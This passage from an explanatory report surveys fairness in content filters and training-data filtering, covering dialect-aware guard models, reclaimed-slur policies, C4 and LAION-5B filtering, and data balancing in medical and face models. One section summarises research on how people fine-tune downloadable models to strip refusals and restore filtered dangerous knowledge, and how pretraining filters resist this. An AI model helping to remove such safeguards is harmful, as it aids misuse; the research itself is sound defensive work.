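A better remedy is to improve how the filter handles the dialect, which usually requires examples from people who use it. Kim and colleagues retrained the kind of classifier behind NSFW-T on their own prompts. When the training data contained only Standard American English, false positive rates for the other dialects differed from the Standard American English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The gap disappeared when all six varieties had equal shares of the training data. However, the same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned that model's version of each dialect, which might differ from how real speakers write.

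Singaporeans mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, often in the same sentence. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Singapore's government technology agency built for this kind of writing. The agency trained it on about 26,000 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. On a test in Singlish, the local variety of English, it had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.70 for Amazon's filter, 0.66 for Microsoft's and 0.64 for OpenAI's.

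Most of this success came from the local comments. With the same design, training only on public English datasets gave an average F1 of 0.45, training only on Singaporean comments gave 0.80, and using both gave 0.82. The developers also tried having a language model translate comments into Malay and Tamil, but this made the filter worse. They suspect the model left out or mistranslated some of the abuse.

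*LionGuard 2* did less well in Tamil, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.73 for Google's filter. Its developers ran these tests, and the Singlish test uses the same harm categories as their filter, which probably helped the filter score well. F1 combines false positives and misses, so the comparison doesn't show whether Singlish speakers now have fewer harmless messages blocked.

Local and general filters can miss different kinds of abuse. The first version, *LionGuard* (2024), flagged an insult to Indian immigrants based on the name of a trade agreement, which three general filters missed. But it failed to flag a comment calling Malaysian residents "leeches", which OpenAI's filter and Llama Guard both caught. A service could run both kinds of filter and block whatever either one flags. This would catch more abuse, but the service would also get the false alarms from both.

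Local people don't always agree on how to label data, as the French results show, and employing them costs money. The Singaporean developers kept the cost much lower by having six people label only a sample, then using the three language models whose labels best matched theirs to label the rest. However, any misunderstanding that the six people and the models share ends up in the filter.

### Written exceptions

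If a guard model takes a written policy, the easiest fix is to add a sentence allowing reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. It doesn't take a written policy, so a platform using it could not add an exception.

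When the researchers gave Google's ShieldGemma the exception, its average score for a policy violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but about 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so greater leniency would raise that score anyway. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two uses apart. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests a slight improvement at most.

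Detailed definitions of the two uses helped some general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, but made Llama 3 less accurate. Wang and Song gave their models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women did not shrink significantly. The definition didn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess rate of missed hate against them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points.

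Chance and Chang's labellers had instructions to assume that the writer belonged to the group. A filter that processes a single post can't determine whether the writer does, and no wording can supply that information.

Human reviewers can look at the conversation and the account. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them. But the filters in these studies made many of their errors with high confidence, so reviewers would never see those cases. To find those errors, a platform also has to give reviewers a random sample of the messages that the filter confidently blocked or allowed.

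## Filtering the training data

Before training a model, developers use rules or classifiers to filter out some web pages, sometimes screening billions of them. Neither a deleted page's author nor the model's users normally find out, so they can't complain as a user can when a content filter blocks their message.

Developers filter training data for several reasons. Much of the raw web is spam or duplicate pages, and training on it wastes computing power. Some material is illegal to possess or reveals private details, and some could teach a model dangerous skills. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) focuses on dangerous skills in models that anyone can download. People who download a model can run it without a content filter and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Removing dangerous material before training leaves them less to recover.

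### How developers choose what to remove

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of filtering strategy. The simplest is to block web addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and scored each address by the words in it, giving worse words more weight.

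Other developers use word lists. For example, Google researchers made the C4 dataset from a 2019 copy of the web and deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally written to keep a search engine from suggesting those words.

A toxicity classifier scores text for abuse, and the developer deletes whatever scores above a threshold. A quality classifier learns to tell text in a trusted collection from ordinary web pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one on 50,000 Wikipedia documents and 50,000 random web pages. Their classifier favours text that resembles Wikipedia, whether or not the text is harmful. For pictures, developers can use the same hash matching that chatbot companies use on uploads.

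Most developers combine several methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually full counts for web pages:

| Step, in order | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Extract the text from 104 crawls of the web | 252.6 billion |
| Remove blocked addresses, spam, repetitive or badly formed pages, and pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion |
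| Remove near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Cut long passages that recur across the collection | 9.7 billion |
| Sort by topic and quality, then choose the training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one page in 80 survived the filtering. The blocklist of web addresses targeted spam and adult content, but most of the other steps had little to do with harm. The quality classifier's examples of good text were mostly questions and answers, including chatbot conversations, so it judged pages by how closely they resembled a helpful reply.

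The developers treated academic PDFs separately and removed 4.9 per cent of them at a privacy check. They asked whether each type of document was meant for the public. They could keep a conference paper that gave someone's name and employer, but had to remove a bank statement with the same details.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Filtering is easiest to justify for illegal images. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to captioned web images. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse images. He used LAION's scores to find the entries most likely to be pornographic, then compared the images with hashes of known abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside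 organisations confirmed many of them.

That is fewer than one entry in a million, but the proportion hardly matters because each image records a crime against a child, and anyone who had downloaded the full set probably possessed some of them. LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links with help from child-protection organisations. Both counts are incomplete because matching misses images that have not been catalogued.

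Deleting these images disadvantages no group of people, and matching makes few mistakes. Most text filters make more mistakes, and deleting the text they flag does disadvantage some groups.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering could stop a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered text. Their filter looked for technical terms such as "pathogen", and about 92 per cent of documents contained too few of them to need further checks. One version of the filter removed the rest. In another, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage of training and let many of them back in. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

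The researchers tested the models for dangerous knowledge by asking questions about related but less hazardous biology. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models trained on the material and then given existing safeguards. This is good evidence that filtering makes a downloadable model harder to misuse, though a determined group with enough text and money could go further than the researchers did.

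A search tool can also supply a model with information that filtering removed. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A second safeguard, applied after training, blocked this, but every combination of defences failed when the models were both trained further and given such passages.

Deleting a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens (words or parts of words). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

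The placeholder version had the larger effect. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model using about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When the researchers deleted whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computing to match the filtered one. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but not of other subjects.

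Rathi and Radford's results for medicine contradict the objection that a model has to understand a danger to refuse to help with it. After being trained to refuse health questions, the model trained on text with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on data with whole documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

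Both studies used models much smaller than today's best, although filtering worked better on larger models in Rathi and Radford's tests. A more important limit is that both studies filtered out knowledge rather than toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that a model needs precise facts, found in few documents, to explain how to alter a virus, but needs no such facts to be abusive. If they are right, the success of filters for weapons knowledge is little evidence for deleting pages with rude words.

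### What the C4 word list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without its word list and compared the two versions. The list had cut the dataset from 395 million pages to 365 million. It removed 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Of the identity terms they examined, those for sexual orientation had the strongest link with deletion. The researchers read 50 documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several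 discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage. The list removed what its makers intended in most of these cases, but it also deleted a good deal of harmless writing.

They then used software to guess each page's variety of English. The last column below gives each group's impact ratio for pages kept:

| Likely variety of English | Pages deleted | Pages kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 93.8% | 1.00 |
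| Other | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0.99 |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 68% | 0.72 |
| African American | 42% | 58% | 0.62 |

The four-fifths rule has no legal force here, but two of the groups would fail it.

However, the software's guesses are unreliable. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, their term for AAVE, to read C4 texts that the same software had assigned to it. The readers found features of the language in 45 per cent of the texts where the software was only just confident, but in only 23 per cent of those where it was most confident. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The 42 per cent figure therefore partly measures how often the blocklist deletes pages about rap music.

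### Women, African American Language and transgender people

Stranisci and Hardmeier avoided guessing who had written a page and counted the people it named. They took five samples of about 103,000 English web documents, matched the names to a database of 10.8 million people, and ran seven filters. They use "post-colonial" for people with origins in former colonies, including minorities in Western countries such as African Americans. These are the shares of mentions that four of the filters removed:

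| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, based on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, partly because of pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. A developer may well want to delete such pages, but deleting them also changes how often women appear in the data and in what roles.

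The two quality filters removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women, and they removed far more text overall. Women made up 21.5 per cent of all mentions before filtering. By the study's figures, the word list would lower that to 21.2 per cent, while the Reddit-based quality filter would raise it to 24.7 per cent. The imbalance in the original web pages was much larger than any change the filters made to it.

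Quality filters are poor at removing harmful text, though. The Wikipedia-based one was less likely to remove harmful sentences than ordinary ones. It kept 90.5 per cent of the sentences that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, compared with 85 per cent of all sentences.

Deas and colleagues ran 16 newer filters, which judge language, toxicity or quality, on web pages in African American Language and in the English associated with White Americans. Thirteen gave the pages in African American Language lower scores, making them more likely to be deleted. Two of the three exceptions were trained on examples that included Wikipedia, which is surprising, since Wikipedia contains little African American Language. The researchers compared average scores, not deletions at a particular threshold, so the result shows the direction of the bias but not how many pages a developer would lose.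 They also used unreliable software to choose the pages, and the two sets may differ in subject as well as dialect.

In a second test, most of the filters gave higher scores to transcripts of real conversations than to tweets and rap lyrics. These transcripts are rare online, so a developer who relies on web pages will have few to keep.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audited four training-data filters and three guard models. One filter, the C4 word list, and all three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, whose gender matches their sex at birth. For the word list, the rates were 76.8 and 48.5 per cent. The other three filters showed little difference or flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often.

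These are not the shares of all mentions that the systems would remove. The researchers calculated them among sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, and this can reverse a comparison. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 sentences about each group:

| | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one filter | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the word list | 970 | 768 |
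| Word list's share of flagged sentences | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Word list's share of all sentences | 9.7% | 7.7% |

The sentence counts are invented, but they fit the published rates, and in this case the word list would remove mentions of transgender people less often. The published rates also don't quite fit the researchers' description. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100 per cent, but for cisgender people they add up to 77 per cent. The audit is a good reason to investigate how filters treat transgender people, but a developer can't use it to work out how many mentions a filter deletes.

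Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences from the audit and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that a filter had flagged. One of these sentences, which a toxicity classifier had flagged, explained how doctors examine warts. But the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, so this figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong. Two students are also too few to represent the people the sentences describe.

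These four studies measure only the loss of text. None of them compared models trained with and without the filters, so they don't show whether a model serves people worse when it has seen less of their writing, although that is a reasonable expectation.

### How filtering can undo data collection

An organisation may pay to collect writing from an underrepresented group and then delete much of it by running its usual filter. Suppose it has a million web pages, 1,000 of them in a minority dialect, and adds another 1,000 in that dialect. Its filter deletes pages at the C4 rates for African American and White-aligned English:

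| | Dialect pages | Other pages | Dialect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.10% |
| After collection | 2,000 | 999,000 | 0.20% |
| After filtering | 1,160 | 937,062 | 0.12% |

The organisation added 1,000 pages in the dialect, but after filtering it had only 160 more than it started with. The new pages still helped, because filtering the original data alone would have left 580 pages. But a progress report written before filtering would show that the dialect's share had doubled.

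Fixing the filter would not be enough either, because most of the shortage of African American Language was there before anyone applied the C4 word list. Deas and colleagues found that the list cut the number of pages the software labelled African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, and their share of the dataset from 0.11 to 0.08 per cent.

### Counting each group before and after

An organisation can find this problem by drawing a random sample of its data before any filtering and labelling the pages from each group it cares about. It runs every filter on the whole sample and calculates the share of each group's pages that each filter keeps. If it applied the filters only in their usual order, an early language check might delete many dialect pages, and a later toxicity filter would look harmless because few of those pages were left.

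The sample has to be large. If 0.11 per cent of pages are in a dialect, a sample of 100,000 contains about 110 of them. A measured deletion rate of 42 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With a million pages, the margin falls to about 3 points.

Counting the pages a filter deletes from each group doesn't show whether the deletions were mistakes. If the filter removes more pages about women than about men, the extra ones could be pornography or biographies. So people who know the language and the subject should read some of the deleted pages from each group, along with some of the kept ones, to estimate how much harmless writing the filter removed and how much harmful writing it missed. They can also correct the group labels, which software often gets wrong.

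If a filter removes much more harmless writing by one group than by others, the organisation could stop using word lists on web data, as Dodge and colleagues recommend. A less drastic option is to use the list only to choose pages for a better classifier to check. When O'Brien and colleagues did this in the last stage of training, they removed 5 per cent of documents instead of 9. Token filtering could keep the rest of a page that has one bad passage, but Rathi and Radford tested it on medical knowledge, not abuse.

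A company that buys a finished model usually can't make these counts, because it never sees the deleted data. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers had become less open about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none gave precise details of what, or how much, they had removed. A buyer can still ask the developer for each group's share of the data before and after filtering.

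## When more data from a group helps that group

The hospital with 50,000 records from city patients and 900 from rural clinics could pay to collect more rural ones. This would help rural patients if the model makes mistakes about them because it was trained on too few of their records. It would help very little if the model is too simple to fit rural patients, or if their records contain too little information about who will come back.

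### Three causes of a gap

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a model's error for a group into three parts:

error = variance + bias + noise

Variance is the part of the error that depends on which examples the model happened to learn from. If only three of the 900 rural patients had asthma and none of them came back, the model may treat asthma as a good sign in rural patients. From a different 900 records, it might have learned the opposite. Variance shrinks with more data because chance patterns like this matter less.

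Bias here means statistical bias, the error that remains because the model can't represent the group's pattern. Suppose the risk of readmission rises steadily with age in the city, but in rural areas it is highest among young farm workers and the very old. A logistic regression with one weight for age can't fit both patterns, however many rural records it is trained on, so the hospital needs a more flexible model.

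Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. If rural patients often come back because they live too far from a pharmacy, and the records don't include that distance, more records of the same kind won't help, but recording the distance might. An input can also be more informative about one group than another. In an example from North Dakota in *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), knowing people's education reduced prediction error about three times as much for women as for men. Carelessly recorded outcomes also add noise, but outcomes that measure the wrong thing are a separate problem that this division doesn't cover.

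Chen and colleagues proved that when the noise differs between two groups, making their errors equal requires either new information or worse predictions than the inputs allow.

They also trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 45 per cent of high-earning women and 39 per cent of high-earning men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut this gap in false negative rates by 40 per cent. But they estimated that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points, and that the gap in false positive rates would stay at about 8 points however many records of the same kind were added.

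Among executives and managers, the model missed 41 per cent of high-earning women but only 16 per cent of high-earning men. The researchers suspect that the inputs explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and suggest splitting the job category into narrower ones.

A group's size alone is a poor predictor of a model's error for that group. Chen and colleagues used a model to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients. Its error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4 per cent of the total, even though 71 per cent of the patients were White.

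### A floor under the error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe how a group's error changes as a dataset grows:

loss = a × m^(−p) + b × n^(−q) + c

Loss measures error, so lower is better. Here m is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups together. The group's share of the examples is called its subgroup allocation. The numbers a, b, p and q determine how quickly the first two terms shrink. The formula includes n because the model can learn things from city patients that are also true of rural ones, for instance that heart failure raises the risk of readmission. The floor, c, is the loss that remains with unlimited data, so it includes the bias and the noise.

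Suppose the total makes no difference and a group's loss is m^(−0.5) + 0.10:

| Examples from the group | Part that data can reduce | Floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Increasing the group's data from 100 examples to 400 reduces its loss by 0.05, and increasing it from 400 to 10,000 reduces the loss by only 0.04 more. The loss can't fall below 0.10, however much data is added. If another group has 10,000 examples and a floor of 0.05, its loss is 0.06. Raising the first group from 100 examples to 10,000 would then cut the gap between them from 0.14 to 0.05.

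When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, the value of other groups' data varied considerably. In a task with pictures of animals and vehicles, almost all the improvement for each group came from its own pictures. In a dataset of skin lesions, patients under 55 benefited from older patients' images, but older patients gained almost nothing from younger patients'. These estimates are uncertain because quite different values of a, b, p and q can fit the same results.

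Under the formula, an organisation that cares only about average performance also has a reason to oversample small groups. An extra example reduces a group's loss most when the group has few examples. If a group is 10 per cent of the population, p is 0.5 and the groups are otherwise equally hard to predict, average loss is lowest when about 19 per cent of the training data comes from that group.

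### When the mix makes no difference

Experiments on balancing groups have produced mixed results. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) describes a chest X-ray study in which a more equal mix of men and women improved results for the underrepresented sex without significantly worsening them for the other. It also describes an Alzheimer's disease study in which the model was more accurate for women, even though the researchers had balanced the scans by age and sex. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reports a case in which an unbalanced training set led to no significant gap between the sexes.

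Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a rule to explain such differences. They took models already trained on a random sample and retrained the last layer on 11 versions of each dataset. The versions were the same size, but a group's share ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The datasets contained chest X-rays, skin lesions, online comments and coloured handwritten digits, and each was divided in several ways, such as by age or by type of image. For each division, they fitted a straight line to the groups' accuracy.

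In the three real datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy for a group rises by 14 percentage points as its share of the data goes from 0 to 100 per cent. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether it was retrained only on them or without them. The skin model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source when it was retrained without any images from that source.

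Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit. One is that a larger share of the retraining data helps a group that was scarce in the original data. Patients with support devices made up less than a fifth of the original X-rays, but increasing their share in retraining didn't reduce the model's loss on them. Whether the original model did badly on a group, or whether the group had very unequal numbers of positive and negative cases, didn't consistently matter either.

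Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis instead. Before a model gives an answer, it converts each image or text into a list of numbers, its latent representation. If older and younger patients with the same disease get similar lists, what the model learns from one group also works for the other. If the lists differ, the model needs examples from both groups.

In the handwritten-digit experiment, the model classified digits as odd or even. It represented red and green digits in much the same way, and changing the share of red digits in the training data made almost no difference to its accuracy on either colour. But it represented digits below 5 differently from those above 5, and its accuracy on each group fell sharply as that group's share shrank.

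The researchers also proved a limit on how much the mix can matter:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2 × separation + change in overall accuracy

Separation here is the total variation distance between two groups' representations, measured among cases with the same true answer. It is 0 if the representations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem compares two yes-or-no classifiers that share one fixed representation and differ only in the last layer. Their training sets differ only in the mix of groups, and both are tested on the same population. If the separation is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 1 percentage point, a group's accuracy can change by at most 5 points.

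The limit also depends on an unstated assumption that the groups have the same base rate. Suppose two groups are equally large, 90 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other are ill, and the representation contains no useful information. A model retrained on the first group might classify everyone as ill, and a model retrained on the second might classify everyone as healthy. Each would be right about half of all patients, but accuracy for the first group would be 90 per cent with the first model and 10 per cent with the second. The researchers reported their results as balanced accuracy, which avoids this problem.

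A small separation therefore guarantees a small effect, but the evidence that a large one leads to a large effect is experimental. Alloula and colleagues found that groups with more separation were usually more sensitive to the mix, including when they retrained whole models or started from scratch, although the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. They then measured separation in two large chest X-ray models to predict what would be worth balancing. Balancing by procedure or camera view raised accuracy by 2 or 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect, as they had predicted.

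All these experiments kept the total number of examples fixed. A flat line shows that swapping one group's examples for another's makes no difference, but more examples from either group might still help both. The groups were also broad, so a result for white and non-white patients can't rule out a benefit from more data on a particular ethnic group.

### Reweighting and resampling

An organisation that can't collect more data can change how much its existing examples count. It can resample the data by repeating examples from small groups or discarding examples from large ones. It can also reweight the data, keeping every example but penalising mistakes on some more heavily during training.

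Discarding data can raise a model's worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it does worst on. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trained models to recognise blond hair in 162,770 photos of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.7 per cent. The researchers then discarded 97 per cent of the photos, keeping 1,387 each of blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women, and worst-group accuracy rose to 85.6 per cent. In the smaller set, a person's sex gave no clue to hair colour, so the model had to rely on the hair itself.

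Across four such tasks, discarding data raised average worst-group accuracy from 73.5 to 78.8 per cent, and reweighting raised it to 78.4. Both methods require group labels, which matter most when the developer chooses between trained models. Without labels at that stage, worst-group accuracy fell by at least 10 points for every method that Idrissi and colleagues tested.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites earlier research in which discarding examples from the majority worked for very large models but giving the minority extra weight did not. This is probably because a very large model can fit every training example perfectly, and extra weight on an example it already gets right changes little. In the experiments by Rolf and colleagues, reweighting helped most when a group was very scarce, but even then it helped less than a better mix of data would have. On a set of book reviews, reweighting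 increased the loss.

Reweighting can also harm the group it seems to protect. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a common version that weights each example by its group and outcome:

weight = (group's share × outcome's share) / (share of examples with both)

In one simulation, a minority made up 20 per cent of patients. The condition affected 13.5 per cent of the minority and 10 per cent of the majority, so the overall rate was 10.7 per cent. Each ill minority patient got a weight of (0.2 × 0.107) / (0.2 × 0.135), or 0.79, while each ill majority patient got 1.07. The model therefore underestimates how common the condition is in the minority.

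Before reweighting, the model missed 30.7 per cent of ill minority patients and about 41 per cent of ill majority patients. Reweighting cut the gap from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three quarters of that reduction came from missing more ill minority patients. The model now missed 36.8 per cent of them, which meant 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the minority group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy and the gap would have seen an improvement with no apparent downside.

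The simulated records were all correct. If doctors had failed to diagnose many minority patients, the recorded rate would be too low, and reweighting might correct some of the error. An organisation has to know whether its own records have this problem before it uses reweighting.

### Data from another source

Taking examples from somebody else is often the cheapest way to get more. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) tested the effect of adding other hospitals' data, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. The study trained models to predict which patients would die and measured the AUC, the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher score than one who survived. For one hospital, training on its own data gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three hospitals with the most similar records raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three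 least similar lowered it to 0.826.

More data reduces variance, but data from a different population teaches the model patterns that don't hold at the hospital that will use it. Which effect is larger depends partly on the model. For a different hospital, adding data from even the three least similar sources slightly improved a neural network.

The overall score may also rise while accuracy falls for one group. At the hospital where similar data raised the AUC to 0.855, worst-group accuracy fell from 75 to 50 per cent. The groups were small, so chance may explain much of that fall. At another hospital, the same strategy raised worst-group accuracy from 58 to 83 per cent.

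*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains one way the harm occurs. In its data, 6.8 per cent of chest X-rays from one source showed pneumonia, compared with 1.3 per cent from another. X-rays carry traces of the machine and hospital that produced them, so a model trained on both sources can lower its error by recognising where an X-ray came from and predicting pneumonia more often for the first source. It will then miss more of the pneumonia cases from the second.

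The researchers compared models trained on one source with models trained on two. Although they tested every model on patients from both sources, adding the second source to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whom the shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the rest. Discarding X-rays until the disease was equally common in both sources often helped, but not always.

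Adding data is most dangerous when the new source supplies only one kind of case. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) began with scans from a Canadian breast-screening programme, which had only 149 suspicious cases among 5,997. They added abnormal scans from two outside collections, while all the normal scans still came from Canada. The model's AUC on Canadian patients fell from 0.737 to about 0.64 with either collection and to 0.620 with both. At the same threshold, the share of suspicious scans it caught fell from 66 per cent to between 53 and 55 per cent.

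The team had prepared all the images in the same way, but a model could still identify each image's source almost perfectly. Since every outside scan was abnormal, a model could classify one correctly just by recognising its source. The cancers in the outside scans were also easier to see than those in a screening programme, so this shortcut may not explain the whole decline.

### A test before paying for collection

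The hospital can estimate the value of more rural records from the 900 it already has. It holds back 260 for testing and trains the model on all the city records plus 40, 160 and then 640 of the rural ones. It repeats this with different random selections and averages the results, which might look like this:

| Rural records used in training | Error for rural patients, if data are scarce | Error for rural patients, if data are not the problem |
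|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% | 19% |
| 160 | 22% | 18% |
| 640 | 18% | 18% |

In the middle column, the first fourfold increase in records lowers the error by 8 points and the second lowers it by 4. If the improvement keeps halving, 2,560 records would lower the error from 18 to 16 per cent, and no number of records would bring it below about 14. If the error for city patients is 10 per cent, more rural records could remove at most half of the 8-point gap. The hospital can then compare the 2-point improvement with the price of the 1,920 new records it would require.

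In the right-hand column, collecting more records would waste money. The hospital should try a more flexible model, ask doctors to check a sample of the recorded outcomes, and look for useful information that the records lack.

These forecasts are reliable only for modest expansions. Rolf and colleagues used pilot samples of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy to choose the best mix for a larger dataset. On average, their choices reduced the worst group's loss more than an equal split did. But across ten pilots, the recommended share for one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002 to 82 per cent. The hospital's test is also small, with 260 records, so an error rate of 18 per cent has a margin of about 5 points either way. The hospital therefore has to repeat the exercise with different records held back.

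If the new records would come from other clinics, the hospital should first get a small sample and train a simple classifier to tell them from its own. Shen and colleagues used such a classifier to rank the 12 hospitals by similarity, and its scores predicted losses in performance better than comparisons of patients' age, race and sex did. The correlation was only −0.30, though, so if the classifier can easily tell the records apart, that is a warning but not enough reason to refuse the data. To decide, the hospital can train the model with and without the sample and compare the false negative rates for its own rural and city patients.

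## Enlarging datasets in practice

An organisation that wants more data about a group can pay people for it, generate artificial examples or gather more from the web. Paying people costs far more per example than the other two methods, but it lets the organisation choose whom to include and ask their permission.

### Face analysis before and after *Gender Shades*

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial services that guess from a photo whether someone is a man or a woman. They built their own test set from photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, because two widely used collections of faces were about 80 and 86 per cent light-skinned. A product could do well on those collections and still fail often for Black women.

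Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again in August 2018 and published the results the next year as *Actionable Auditing*. They added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. These are the error rates:

| Service | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
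| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, started new collections focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. IBM used broader data and also replaced its service with a new version. Neither company published an experiment that changed only the data, so outsiders can't tell how much the data contributed, though people often cite the improvement as proof that better data fixes bias.

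Amazon and Kairos had error rates close to the other three companies' old ones, which suggests that public criticism pushed those three to act, whatever changes they made. The three companies knew which test they had failed, and Raji and Buolamwini reused its photos, so the new figures may be better than the services would have achieved on unfamiliar faces. The photos were also formal portraits, which are easier to classify than most pictures people take of themselves.

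### Collections that wronged the people in them

Companies now wanted more varied faces, and some got them without proper consent. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photos from the picture-sharing site Flickr, with measurements of each face, to help researchers make facial recognition fairer. In March NBC News reported that IBM had not told the people in the photos, and that it was very hard to get a picture removed. The photos had Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse, but the photographer grants the licence, and the person in the picture may not know about it. Illinois residents later sued IBM under a state law that requires consent before a company collects measurements of someone's face.

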